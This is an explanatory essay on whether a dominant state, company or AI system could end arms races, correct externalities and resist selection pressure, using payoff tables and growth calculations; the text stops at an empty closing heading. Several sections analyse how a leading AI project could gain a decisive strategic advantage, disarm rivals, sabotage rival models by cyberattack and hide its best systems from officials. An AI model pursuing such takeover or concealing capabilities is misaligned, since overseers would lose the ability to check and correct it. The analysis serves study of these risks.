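# Limits on a Dominant Actor's Power to Redirect Economic and Competitive Dynamics

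## What would make an actor dominant, and what would it have to stop?

A dominant actor is a state, company, group or artificial intelligence (AI) system whose capability far exceeds that of all others, whether or not it uses that capability to rule. Arguably none exists today, but some people who study AI think it could produce one. Several American companies say they want to build AI that outperforms humans at most or all cognitive tasks. A small lead in such systems might widen, since better AI can do more of the research behind the next version. Partly for that reason, Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, see some chance that the United States will have such systems well before any other country.

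A dominant actor might be able to do what no government or treaty reliably does now, such as call off an arms race or stop companies from cutting corners to beat each other to market. Or it might be as subject to these pressures as everyone else. Much depends on how dominant it is and which pressure it is trying to stop.

### Degrees of dominance

The mildest form of dominance is market leadership, where a firm outsells its competitors. The bar is somewhat higher in European competition law, where a firm is dominant if it can act, to an appreciable extent, independently of its competitors, customers and consumers. Even then, its dominance covers one market, and it is still subject to state laws.

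AI companies have blurred the line between firms and states. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power*, the US government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. Even a company with a large budget has no army, but this gap in funding suggests that a dominant actor could start out as a company.

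The leading power is a state stronger than any other. The size of its lead matters a good deal, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two tiers of military advantage that AI might bring. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its adversaries in most contests, for instance with a cyberweapon that wrecks a country's infrastructure, but they could still answer an all-out attack with nuclear weapons. A "strategic monopoly" would remove that last protection and let one state decide its rivals' fate.

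A similar distinction applies to economic strength. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) models two competing economies to examine when an early lead in AI fades and when it compounds. A leader has a decisive economic advantage once the feedback between its technology, its use of that technology and its investment keeps widening the gap. An online summary of the report puts the threshold at an income gap of 100 to one that is still growing, and between 40 and 60 per cent of the simulated cases reached it, depending on the assumptions. These percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly and that nobody loses control of it. Even a leader with a hundred times its rival's income would not necessarily be able to control what the rival does.

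An actor gains the power to give orders when it has a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it take complete control of the world if it chose to. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2014, according to Mateusz's *Counter considerations on AI arms races*. Patell and Guest use a newer, stricter definition, which requires that the holder can secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and sustain that position indefinitely. An actor that met Bostrom's definition for only a year would not meet theirs. Patell and Guest doubt that AI will give anyone such an advantage, partly because the holder would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to below a disastrous level.

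Whether a technology makes an actor dominant depends on what its rivals have. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short reference entry, points out that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient now, and that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper critical of national races towards human-level AI, similarly argues that very advanced AI might plausibly overwhelm competitors who have only today's systems, but that those competitors will have better systems by then, and AI slightly behind the best may be enough to resist.

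Mateusz adds that an actor can be much more powerful than others and still be far from controlling them. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and did not get the governments it wanted. The post also cites North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants use stone-age tools and have violently repelled attempts at contact. The island is weaker evidence than the wars because, as Mateusz concedes, no industrial state has had much to gain there.

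An actor can also have the advantage without using it. Patell and Guest propose that the United States should find ways to show that it would not threaten other countries' survival even if it easily could. A state that kept such a promise would be dominant without ruling other countries.

The extreme case of a dominant actor is a singleton, which Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". According to Bostrom, a singleton can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world government on Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach, because they could challenge it.

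A world dictatorship or a democratic world republic would be a singleton, and so might a superintelligent machine that enforced a few background rules and was otherwise almost invisible in daily life. Bostrom also allows for a moral code that everyone follows because its followers favour one another and penalise the rest. A singleton could contain a huge variety of independent agents with their own aims, as a liberal democracy does.

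Bostrom goes on to say that all possible singletons share "the ability to solve global coordination problems", including arms races. The two powers alone don't support a claim this strong. Ordinary governments levy taxes and allocate territory, and many face no serious challenger at home, yet companies under their rule still race each other and drivers still pollute. An actor could be perfectly secure and tax the whole planet, and still be unable to steer what its subjects do to one another. So knowing that an actor is a singleton, with no equals, doesn't tell us how much it could change.

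### Races

One kind of competitive pressure is a race, in which each party does something it would prefer that no one did, because it would lose its position if it alone held back. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute races between states to the lack of any authority above them, because a state that cannot count on help relies on its own strength, even if it has no wish to dominate anyone.

Suppose two states, A and B, must each decide whether to build a new weapon. The table gives the value of each outcome to A and then to B, with higher numbers better.

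| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by restraining and 2 by racing. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and because the table is symmetrical, the same is true for B. Both race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if they both restrained. Neither can do better by stopping alone, since its payoff would fall from 2 to 1.

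This is the prisoner's dilemma, usually credited to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked on it at RAND in 1950. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the general condition as T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation to race alone (4 in the table), R the reward for mutual restraint (3), P the punishment for mutual racing (2) and S the "sucker's" payoff for restraining alone (1). Any other numbers in the same order would create the same dilemma. Each state needs to know only its own payoffs to see that racing is better for it. Even if it were certain that the other would hold back, racing would still yield 4 instead of 3.

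*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theoretic scenarios for testing AI models, includes a case with this structure. The defence minister of a mid-sized state is negotiating with a rival over drones that kill without human confirmation. The two sides stay at rough parity if both keep to a verifiable limit, but if only one does, the other gains a decisive advantage in the air.

Researchers dispute whether the contest over AI is a prisoner's dilemma. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites work by Katzke and Futerman and by Young, who regard it as a trust dilemma. They argue that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly everything, makes war and loss of control so likely that even the winner would regret it. In the table, this would lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to, say, 2. Each state would then do best to hold back if the other did, and would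 race only if it expected the other to race. The difference matters for stopping the contest, because good assurances that the other state will hold back might end a trust dilemma but would not help in a prisoner's dilemma.

A contest can look like a race without being one. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a player receives 2.4 per round for developing AI unsafely while the other is careful, 2 if both are unsafe, 1 if both are careful and 0.6 for being careful alone. Two unsafe players do better in each round than two careful ones, so the game is a dilemma only because the risk of disaster builds up over the rounds. Without that risk, the expected totals for mutual care and mutual unsafe development are in the ratio 59 to 68. Once the maximum risk passes about 13 per cent (1 − 59/68), mutual care is worth more overall,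 though unsafe development still yields more in every round. A dominant actor looking only at short-run results could therefore miss that a race was under way.

### Externalities and selection pressure

An externality is a harm or benefit that an action brings to people other than the one who decides on it. A household that heats with a wood stove saves on its gas bill, while the neighbours breathe some of the smoke. The household has no rival to fall behind if it stops. It burns wood because it keeps the saving while most of the harm falls on others.

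Small harms of this sort can add up to very large ones. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom imagines an action open to almost everybody that saves each person who takes it some fraction of a year's income, but would devastate civilisation if half the world's population took it. He thinks a saving of less than 1 per cent might be enough to tempt that half. The figure is a guess, but the argument doesn't depend much on it. If people became twice as altruistic, so that it took 2 per cent to tempt half of them, the change would avert disaster only if the saving was between 1 and 2 per cent.

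Selection pressure is the tendency of types that grow or survive better to make up a rising share of a population, whatever anyone wants. It does not require bad incentives. For example, weekly mowing cuts down tall weeds before they seed but misses those that flower close to the ground, so after some years the lawn is full of low weeds, even though no one chose or wanted that result.

The payoff table shows how this can produce the same result as a race. Suppose many firms meet in random pairs, each firm always restrains or always races, and those with higher payoffs expand faster. If a share *x* of the firms are racers, a restrainer earns 3 − 2*x* on average and a racer earns 4 − 2*x*. Racers earn exactly 1 more whatever *x* is, so their share keeps rising. The average over all firms is 3 − *x*, so it falls from 3 towards 2 even though no firm changes its conduct. Real markets are usually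 more forgiving, and a firm with loyal customers or cash reserves can keep restraining itself for a long time. But persuading firms to behave better would not be enough where the better-behaved ones keep shrinking, which is why Bostrom's note on singletons discusses reshaping the conditions of success themselves.

### Where the races are

A dominant actor could face races with outsiders, among its subjects, and among its own parts. Ending one of these races would not necessarily end the others.

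In Bostrom's analysis of vulnerable worlds, a state that could perfectly enforce every rule inside its borders would still face other states with strong reasons to strike first. Stronger domestic control may even have made wars between states worse in the past, since the bloodiest ones drew on modern governments' ability to tax, conscript and spread propaganda.

Defeating outside rivals does not necessarily end competition among an actor's own subjects. A singleton has no outside rivals by definition, but the independent agents that Bostrom allows inside it could still compete for customers, land or influence, and pollution from one would still affect its neighbours. A singleton would also lack a useful outside pressure. A state that adopts a ruinous economic system today may lose people to emigration or fall behind its neighbours, and Bostrom observes that a bad singleton would face no such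 correction.

Competition can also be internal, among the parts of a single organisation or regime. Ministries compete for budgets, and provinces compete for investment. Copies of an AI system might compete in a similar way if they had separate tasks and earned resources by their results. Such a regime could look unified to its subjects even while its departments competed with each other.

The question is whether an actor with far more capability than everyone else could redirect these processes, meaning stop them or change their course to produce an outcome it chose. Whether it would want to, and whether its choice would be good, are separate questions. An actor might redirect only some of these processes, or succeed for a decade and then fail.

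Four things might limit a dominant actor's power. Rivals may remain strong enough to resist it or force it to keep competing. It may lack the knowledge to choose well because, as the economist Friedrich Hayek argued, the facts about an economy are scattered among many people and hard to gather in one place. The officials, companies or machines that carry out its orders may not do what it asked (the delegation problem). And its control may decay over time, even if it began with no rivals, enough knowledge and reliable obedience.

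## How could a dominant actor end a race or correct an externality?

In the payoff table above, A and B race because racing is worth 1 more than restraint to each of them, whatever the other does. Neither state can change that difference, but a dominant actor might be able to. If it made racing worth even slightly less than restraint, both states would hold back, even if they didn't trust or like each other. This is the simplest reason to think that dominance is enough to end a race.

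*Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) considers any competition in which people can get ahead by sacrificing something else they value, so that those who make the sacrifice push out those who don't. Spare resources, physical limits and coordination currently limit such competition, but Alexander expects technology to weaken all three. He hopes for a "Gardener", an entity that would overcome these competitive pressures and optimise for human values.

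The blog Nintil replies that Alexander is too pessimistic, partly because he seems to assume that people are 100 per cent selfish, when 95 per cent selfishness would already change the outcome. Whether it would depends on how much a racer harms others relative to what it gains. In the table, a state that races gains 1 and the other loses 2. If the racing state gave the other's losses 5 per cent of the weight of its own, it would count that loss as 0.1 and race anyway. It would hold back only if the weight exceeded 50 per cent. A weight of 5 per cent is enough only where the harm to others is more than 20 times the gain, which may be true of some pollution.

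When goodwill is not enough, a dominant actor has four main options. It can remove the rivals, ban the harmful action and enforce the ban, use taxes and subsidies, or take ownership of everything the action affects.

### Removing rivals and policing them

A race needs at least two parties, so a dominant actor can end one by conquering, disarming or absorbing the other side. This may be enough for a race between states. Removing competitors is less useful within a state, where a ruler that closed every car maker but one would end the race between them but create a monopoly. It also does nothing about externalities such as wood smoke.

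A ban leaves the parties in place but lowers their expected payoff from racing. If the actor catches a racer with probability *p* and imposes a penalty *F*, the expected penalty is *pF*. A party gains 1 from racing, so the ban deters it when *pF* is more than 1. An actor that catches half of all racers needs a penalty above 2, and one that catches 10 per cent needs a penalty above 10.

A penalty of 10 is larger than the best payoff in the table, which is 4. A company can't lose more than it owns, so an actor that rarely detects racing may be unable to impose a large enough penalty. If the heaviest penalty it can impose is 4, it has to catch more than a quarter of racers.

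Mistaken punishments make policing harder still. Suppose the actor catches 10 per cent of racers but also wrongly punishes 5 per cent of those who hold back. Deterrence depends on the difference between the two rates, so the penalty must now be above 20. A state that obeys the ban then loses about 1 on average to mistaken punishments (5 per cent of 20), which cuts its payoff from 3 to 2. It would also have got 2 in the race, so the ban would stop the race but leave everyone no better off.

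With accurate detection, though, a ban takes few resources to enforce, because a ban that works deters everyone from racing and leaves no one to penalize. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, compares a world government to an officer who fines herders for overgrazing a shared field. Cutting the use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, required a treaty that countries might not have followed. Assadi says that under a world government, it would have been domestic environmental regulation, which almost every country manages with some success.

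### Taxes, subsidies and ownership

A ban treats every case alike, which is wasteful if the action is worth much more to some people than to others. Suppose three households save £50, £150 and £300 a year by burning wood, and each does £100 of harm a year to its neighbours. If all three burn wood, they save £500 and do £300 of harm, a net gain of £200. A ban reduces both figures to zero. Under a yearly tax of £100 per stove, only the household that saves £50 would stop. The other two would still save £450 and do £200 of harm, a net gain of £250. To set the tax, the actor needs to know how much harm the smoke does, but not how much each household saves.

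A tax of more than 1 on each state that races can also end the race, if the actor can see who is racing. A subsidy for restraint affects each state's choice in the same way but costs the actor far more. It would have to pay each state more than 1, so more than 2 in total, while the two states together gain only 2 from ending the race, as their payoffs rise from 2 to 3 each. A rich actor without the power to tax or punish could only offer such payments, whereas one with that power may get the same restraint for just the cost of monitoring.

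If one owner held both A and B and kept everything they earned, it would choose restraint without anyone threatening it, because their combined earnings are 6 if both restrain, 5 if one races and 4 if both race.

The same applies to a shared field. Suppose 100 herders use it, and an extra cow brings its owner 1 but does 2 worth of damage to the grass. The herder bears only a hundredth of the damage, 0.02, and so adds the cow. Someone who owned the field and all the herds would bear the full 2 and would not add it. Dividing the field into private plots would also help, since each herder would then damage only their own grass, but smoke can't be confined to one owner's plot. Whoever owned both A and B would still need managers to run them, and those managers might keep competing for the owner's favour.

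### Changing what selection rewards

The cases so far involve a fixed set of players whose choices change. Selection pressure is harder to deal with because it operates even when nobody changes their conduct. Bostrom (2004) argues in *The Future of Human Evolution* that if selection began to work against the things people value, only a singleton could stop it.

The argument starts from two imagined futures populated mainly by "uploads", computer copies of human minds. In one, uploads outsource arithmetic, language and eventually decisions about their own lives to specialised modules, because the modules are more efficient. Uploads that insist on doing their own thinking are less efficient and lose out to competitors. The result could be a rich and technologically advanced society with no one conscious in it. In the other future, the workers may still be conscious but do only drudgery, because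 play, music and friendship no longer help anyone compete.

Bostrom argues only that recent progress is a poor reason to dismiss either future, not that either is likely. Incomes have been able to rise because human reproduction is slow and people today have fewer children than they could support, but a population of uploads might double in days. Art and play might survive as ways of showing off, like the peacock's tail. Bostrom is sceptical, because uploads may have no mates to impress and an auditor could check their abilities with fewer resources than a display would take.

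One response would be to prevent the ruthless types from arising. Error-correcting codes could make copying almost perfect, so random mutation is probably manageable. But new types can also come from learning, growing up or combining modules in new ways, and a society might have to ban experimentation altogether to stop all of that. Even a ban would fail if the original population already contained ruthless types. Bostrom thinks it does, since some people alive now would happily copy themselves many times and give up leisure to get ahead.

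The remaining option is to change which types selection favors. Bostrom prefers taxing outsourcing to banning it, because a tax lets it continue where it brings the greatest returns. The revenue could support the types that people want to keep, which only need to do best in some niche.

Bostrom gives three reasons why a dominant actor might still be needed to preserve a way of life, even if people who value it can spend their own money on it in a free market. Powerful competitors may rob them or get laws changed in their own favour. Their values may drift, so that more people abandon the way of life than take it up. And if a million people all want it to exist in the distant future, each may leave the others to pay for it.

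The last step of the argument is that a local power can't sustain such a policy. Taxing its most productive members slows its growth, and rivals without such a tax outgrow it, so selection continues among states instead of within them. A singleton avoids this problem because it has no rivals.

### How fast would a local power fall behind?

Suppose one type grows 3 per cent a year, compounding continuously, and another, which spends more on things it values, grows 2 per cent. The one-point gap halves the slower type's size relative to the faster one in about 69 years (ln 2 ÷ 0.01). By then the faster type has grown eightfold and the slower type fourfold. If they started at the same size, the slower type is much richer, but its share of the total has fallen from half to a third.

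A levy can stop the faster-growing type from outgrowing the slower one. Suppose the two have equal holdings, which grow 3 and 2 per cent a year. If the faster type pays the slower type 0.5 per cent of its holdings each year, both grow 2.5 per cent, and their shares stay equal for as long as the levy lasts. But an outsider who doesn't pay the levy still grows 3 per cent a year, so the bloc's holdings halve relative to the outsider's in about 139 years.

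The bloc gives up less growth if it aims to preserve less. To keep the slower type at a tenth of the bloc's wealth, it needs a levy of only 0.1 per cent, and the bloc then grows 2.9 per cent a year. At that rate, it would take almost 700 years to halve in size relative to the outsider. So a local power could protect a small share of what it values for a very long time by human standards.

Bostrom warns that the long run may be short for uploads. If all these growth rates were a hundred times higher, the 139 years would shrink to about 17 months. Powers that expected to be overtaken might also drop their policies well before it happened.

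All of this assumes that the valued things slow growth significantly. In a 2012 post on his blog Reflective Disequilibrium, Carl Shulman questions how much they would. He imagines two civilisations settling the same region of space. The "Eudaimonians" like to fill star systems with happy people, while the "Locusts" care only about expanding as fast as possible. Shulman concludes, as in the post's title, that spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading. Patient Eudaimonians might compete as hard as the Locusts at first and turn to happiness once they were safe. In the growth example, both types would then grow 3 per cent during the contest, leaving nothing to correct. The plan depends on the Eudaimonians still wanting the same things after a very long wait.

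Bostrom also concedes that a struggle between the two types need not wipe out the less efficient one. Alliances would probably shift, with both types on each side. If advanced minds could bind themselves permanently to an ally, some of the less efficient type might end up safe inside the winning coalition. He regards this as a wasteful and risky way to reach what would in effect be a singleton anyway.

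### A race that outruns the police

Settling space is an extreme case, since those who leave first may be beyond a dominant actor's reach. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models a wave of interstellar colonists. Each colony grows for a while and then launches "seeds" towards other stars. Nobody enforces property rights in empty systems, so whoever lands first keeps them. Hanson also assumes that colonists want different things, or can come to, and that the process has run long enough for selection to determine which colonists are at the front.

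Let *x* be the distance between one generation of colonies and the next, and *T* the time between them. Each colony launches *N* seeds, and one in *A* survives the trip, so each colony leaves *N*/*A* successors while there are still plenty of empty systems.

If colonies at the front each left several successors, some line of colonists could accept fewer successors in exchange for speed, perhaps by launching sooner, and become the new front without dying out. This process stops only when *x*/*T* is as high as it can be with *N*/*A* at least 1. In the standard case *N*/*A* is then exactly 1, so if one seed in a thousand survives, each colony launches a thousand seeds to replace itself.

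Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and moves on. Colonists at the front value whatever keeps them there, and even those who fall behind mostly try to catch up instead of building lasting civilisations. This result depends heavily on selection acting over many generations. *Space races*, a paper on fast settlement of the universe, contrasts Hanson's short hops with long-range colonisation, which takes few generations and so gives selection less time to act.

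Property rights are the obvious remedy, and Assadi suggests that a world government could assign plots in space and tax them, but such rights would be difficult to enforce. In a mailing-list exchange about the paper, Hanson (1998) pointed out that colonisation without property rights already happens at the fastest possible speed, so any effective rule would slow it down. If some colonists then slipped ahead, the resources needed to catch them would grow roughly exponentially with their lead. If the resources needed doubled with each year's head start, catching someone with a ten-year lead would take about a thousand times as much as catching them at once.

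A dominant actor would therefore have to act early. In Hanson (2008), the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during "a crucial era". Bostrom suggests that a singleton could delay large-scale settlement until it knew how to build colonists who, along with their offspring, would have a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws. He considers this "at root a technical problem". It may be, but a single batch of disobedient colonists could restart the race beyond the singleton's reach.

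### Stopping races without a dominant actor

Races can also be ended, and externalities corrected, without a dominant actor. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* examines what could prevent an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen.

Assadi's main historical example is the rise of farming. Farmers got more food from a given area than hunter-gatherers did, so they had larger populations and tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming, even though early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease. Nobody could have coordinated Stone Age people across the world to prevent it. He offers this as a plausible reading, and admits in the podcast that we have no memoirs from people saying they didn't want to become farmers.

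Selection seems less harsh in the modern world. Many countries, for instance, restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although Assadi thinks this makes them less competitive. He suspects that the freedom to adopt such policies is temporary. Technology now changes so fast that selection has little time to favour the institutions best suited to any one stage. If progress slowed, selection might catch up, and population growth might eventually bring incomes back to subsistence.

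Assadi identifies three conditions that could each prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong multilateral coordination, and a strong defensive advantage. Of these, only a world government would be a dominant actor.

As Assadi recounts, the political economist Elinor Ostrom found communities that coordinated their use of a shared resource without a ruler. The ecologist Garrett Hardin had assumed that only a state could save such a resource, by managing it directly or enforcing property rights. In the 1970s, for example, the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided their waters into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each fisher then moved along one spot every day.

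The fishers policed themselves, and the earlier calculation helps to explain why this worked. Anyone who cheated would have to fish in a spot assigned to someone else that day, so the chance of detection was close to 1 and a modest penalty would be enough to deter cheating.

States have a harder time, because they can hide weapons and can't easily bind themselves to keep a promise. Assadi discusses possible remedies, including money that states would deposit in advance and forfeit if they broke a treaty, and robots that two rivals would build together to enforce one. A 2015 programming contest gives a reason for caution. Entrants had to write nuclear warhead inspection software that looked legitimate but could be used to cheat. The winning program could pass an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead, so a state could have used it to get credit for dismantling fakes.

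Unlike force, agreements also require that everyone prefer the race to end, as A and B would. Shulman's Locusts want only to expand, so they would have no reason to sign, and someone would have to stop them or keep them out.

A group with a defensive advantage can keep outsiders out. Some hunter-gatherers on remote islands, perhaps including the Andaman Islands, kept their way of life because farmers had no ships that could reach them. In the growth example, the outsider might become twice or ten times as rich as the bloc without being able to take anything from it. The bloc could keep its levy, but the outsider would still get most of whatever nobody yet owned.

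Assadi uses the three conditions to set a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future. If such a future is inevitable when all three are absent, its probability must be at least the probability that all three are absent. He calculates this by multiplying the probability of no world government, the probability of no strong coordination given no world government, and the probability of no strong defensive advantage given neither of the other two.

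He gives no numbers. Purely as an illustration, values of 70, 60 and 80 per cent give a bound of about 34 per cent. A 10 per cent chance that humanity dies out or loses control to AI first would reduce it to about 30 per cent.

Assadi concludes, correctly, that we can be very confident that humanity will choose its future only if we are very confident that at least one of the conditions will hold. That confidence can come from several moderate judgements. Someone who gave each condition a 79 per cent chance of holding, even if the earlier ones failed, would put the chance that all three fail at about 1 per cent (0.21³). The chance that humanity doesn't choose its future could still be much higher, because a condition can hold without doing any good. Assadi thinks world government, for example, would make it possible to avoid an evolutionary future but would not guarantee it.

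### Would it want the race to end?

A dominant actor may have reasons not to use these instruments. Suppose a ruler takes 10 per cent of whatever A and B earn. It collects 0.6 if both show restraint and 0.4 if both race, so ending the race would bring it an extra 0.2. But if it also sells weapons to both while they race, and makes a profit of more than 0.1 from each, it does better when the race continues. Subjects who are busy competing with each other may also be less of a threat to it.

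Some competition may be worth keeping. Assadi does not object to contests set up for a purpose, such as elections or markets in which firms compete for customers. Hanson thinks competition helps keep institutions from decaying.

An actor might also end races to protect itself. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, argues that stagnation could make a global totalitarian state more secure, since avoiding all change is easier than working out which changes are dangerous. Bostrom accepts that a singleton could increase the risk of a permanent, worldwide oppressive regime, and treats what to promote now as a separate question from his argument.

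Assadi points out that competition can also change what the competitors value, so even if one of them later gets the chance to stop the race, it will choose a future that already reflects the competition. A state or an AI system that came to dominate by putting speed ahead of everything else might see no reason to slow down.

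## How large a lead would it need, and who could check it?

Fines, bans and taxes work only on parties that the dominant actor can compel. The developer of the world's strongest chess engine can beat every other engine but cannot stop anyone from writing a new one. Much of the disagreement about AI and world control is over whether, and how, a lead gives an actor the power to restrict what others do.

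Mateusz describes two positions short of a decisive strategic advantage. A country might be able to win a war against all its main rivals, but with sizeable losses, or it might only get better terms in negotiations. Suppose A is in the first position, and a war would lower its payoff by 5 in the payoff table's units. If B races while A restrains, A's payoff falls from 3 to 1. A would lose more by going to war than by letting B race, so B has little reason to believe A's threat to do so.

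### What turns a lead into control

Suppose two AI projects improve along the same path, one *L* months ahead of the other. Each project's AI systems do the research behind their own successors, and each round of research takes *t* months and doubles capability. The leader is then *L*/*t* doublings ahead, which makes it 2^(*L*/*t*) times as capable as its rival. Nobody has a scale on which capability doubles this neatly, but the formula shows why the same lead in months gives a much larger advantage when rounds are shorter.

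With a six-month lead, if a round takes one month, the leader is six doublings ahead and 64 times as capable as its rival. If a round takes four months, the leader is only one or two rounds ahead at any given moment, so it is two or four times as capable.

Whether a lead is large enough depends on the balance between attack and defence. If capability doubles every *t* months and the leader needs *k* times its rival's capability to overpower it, the leader needs a lead of *t* × log₂ *k* months.

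| Advantage needed | Lead with one-month rounds | Lead with four-month rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 month | 4 months |
| 10 times | 3.3 months | 13.3 months |
| 100 times | 6.6 months | 26.6 months |

A six-month lead is more than enough for a tenfold advantage if each round takes one month, but less than half the lead needed if each round takes four months.

The leader also needs time to use its advantage. A cyberattack is probably the fastest method, since an attacker could delete a rival's models or plant hard-to-trace errors in its training code. But the rival can use its own AI to find and fix its weaknesses, which may take less skill than breaking in. Other methods are slower. Elections come years apart, and earning enough money to buy up the world's AI chips would probably take longer than six months. By then, the rival would have reached the level the leader started from.

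Some early writers on AI expected rounds of improvement to take hours or even seconds, because computer chips run much faster than brains. Training a successor model now seems to take three to six months. Developers can change the software around a model much faster, though it is unclear how far such changes can go. New chip factories and power stations take months or years to build, however good the design.

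The leader's advantage also depends on whether returns diminish. In the calculation above, every doubling takes the same time, so the advantage never changes. Suppose instead that the first doubling takes one month, the second two, the third three, and so on. After six months the leader has doubled three times and its rival hasn't started, so the leader is eight times as capable. After three years the leader has doubled eight times and the rival seven, so the leader is only twice as capable.

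If later doublings come faster, a modest lead can become overwhelming. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes a quarter less time than the one before. Eight months in, the leader has doubled twice and a rival six months behind has not yet doubled, so the gap is fourfold. Six months later, the leader has doubled seven times and the rival twice, so the gap is 32-fold.

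The older evidence points towards diminishing returns. Each further equal cut in a language model's prediction error has required multiplying the resources used, and algorithms improved at a roughly steady rate for years even though the field's funding and staff grew quickly. But most of that evidence comes from a period when people did nearly all the research.

### How a project could become a government

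*AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress note from the research organisation Forethought, describes how the project in the lead could end up ruling without anyone planning it. The first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most cognitive work, has to decide whom or what the AI will obey. The obvious choice is the project's governing board, at least when the written rules are unclear or need changing. The board would then control that AI and any successors it builds.

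If AGI quickly improves itself into superintelligence, the board might gain a decisive strategic advantage. Forethought thinks a project with that advantage could plausibly automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, raise its own army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building superintelligence. It would in effect be the world's government, and would give power back, for example by publishing its models, only if it chose to.

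The argument depends on AI progress being fast, lasting a long time and needing little from anyone outside the project. Forethought says we don't know whether any of these conditions will hold, and that other actors might check the project quickly. Four-month rounds would give them much more time to do so than monthly rounds.

### Coalitions and suppliers

A leader that could defeat any one rival may still lose to all of them together. If strengths add up, a leader four times as capable as each of its rivals can match four of them but not five. A leader 64 times as capable would face a serious challenge only from a coalition of more than 64. In multiplayer strategy games, players tend to gang up on whoever is ahead, and the game often settles into two balanced blocs.

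Coalitions against a leader form more easily in games than in real politics, because players can talk instantly and usually care only about winning. The second to tenth most powerful states could often combine against the first, but they seldom do. A coalition of AI developers would also struggle to keep secrets. The leader could get a discovery if any one of the coalition's many members leaked or sold it, while the coalition would have to get into a single well-guarded project. Cutting the leader off from everyone else's inventions would take something close to a worldwide embargo, and a coalition that could enforce one might be able to shut the leader down anyway.

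Rivals can also limit the leader without joining forces. Even a developer with no hope of coming first can shorten the time in which the leader has a large advantage by staying close behind, so fear of a dominant actor gives everyone else another reason to race.

The leader's need for trade also limits its power. A project that keeps its best AI to itself earns nothing from it, while competitors that sell theirs can spend the revenue on more chips and research. The project also needs other people's inventions and has to pay for them.

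The usual reply is that a rich backer can cover the bills for a few years, and the project may need only a few months. Few investors could replace a company's revenue at the current scale of spending, but a large government could. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a listing from a research organisation that tracks AI, puts spending on computing and infrastructure by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023.

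### Governments, bombs and chips

Forethought thinks that a private company is less likely to become a world government than a project led by one state or several. The company's own government starts with far more police and soldiers. It can also monitor the company and take control of it, or threaten to, once the company is clearly becoming too powerful.

A government might still step in too late. If its police and armed forces came to depend on the company's AI to defend them against other AI, taking over the company would mean confronting the supplier of their defences. The company could also use its best systems only internally, so that officials underestimated them. Even a successful takeover would only transfer the lead to a state, which no higher authority could take over.

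Other countries could still threaten war. In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that AGI will not give any state a reliable way to destroy a well-prepared opponent's nuclear weapons or a perfect defence against them. The attacker could not test its plan under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, keep systems off computer networks or find other ways to deliver a bomb.

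This contradicts Forethought's suggestion that a superintelligent project might disarm everyone bloodlessly, and Fearon's argument is stronger if the lead is only moderate. If an attacker has an independent 99 per cent chance of disabling each of 100 warheads, it has only a 37 per cent chance of disabling them all (0.99¹⁰⁰). To have a 99 per cent chance of disabling them all, it would need about a 99.99 per cent chance against each one. A very large lead might make that possible, but the attacker would still be risking its cities on an untested calculation.

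Fear of such an attack may matter even if the attack is impossible. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, points out that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology. A state that thinks its rival is about to neutralise its weapons might strike first, which would be a disastrous way of checking the rival's power.

Countries could also threaten to withhold parts needed to make chips. Forethought suggests that such threats, or threats of war, might get them access to the leader's model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI system. A leader can also withhold chips from others, as the United States has done by restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022.

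A cut-off takes time to work because it stops new chips from arriving but leaves existing ones running. A project that doubled its capability every month on the chips it already had might hardly be slowed before it was 64 times as capable as its rival. A project that needed several times more computing power each year would soon be slowed. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing fourfold a year.

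An alliance that contained the whole chip supply chain would not face this threat. Forethought favours an alliance of democracies, mainly to protect against autocracy, but an alliance this broad would also face fewer outside checks because fewer powerful states would be left to oppose it.

### Why the same lead buys less control over time

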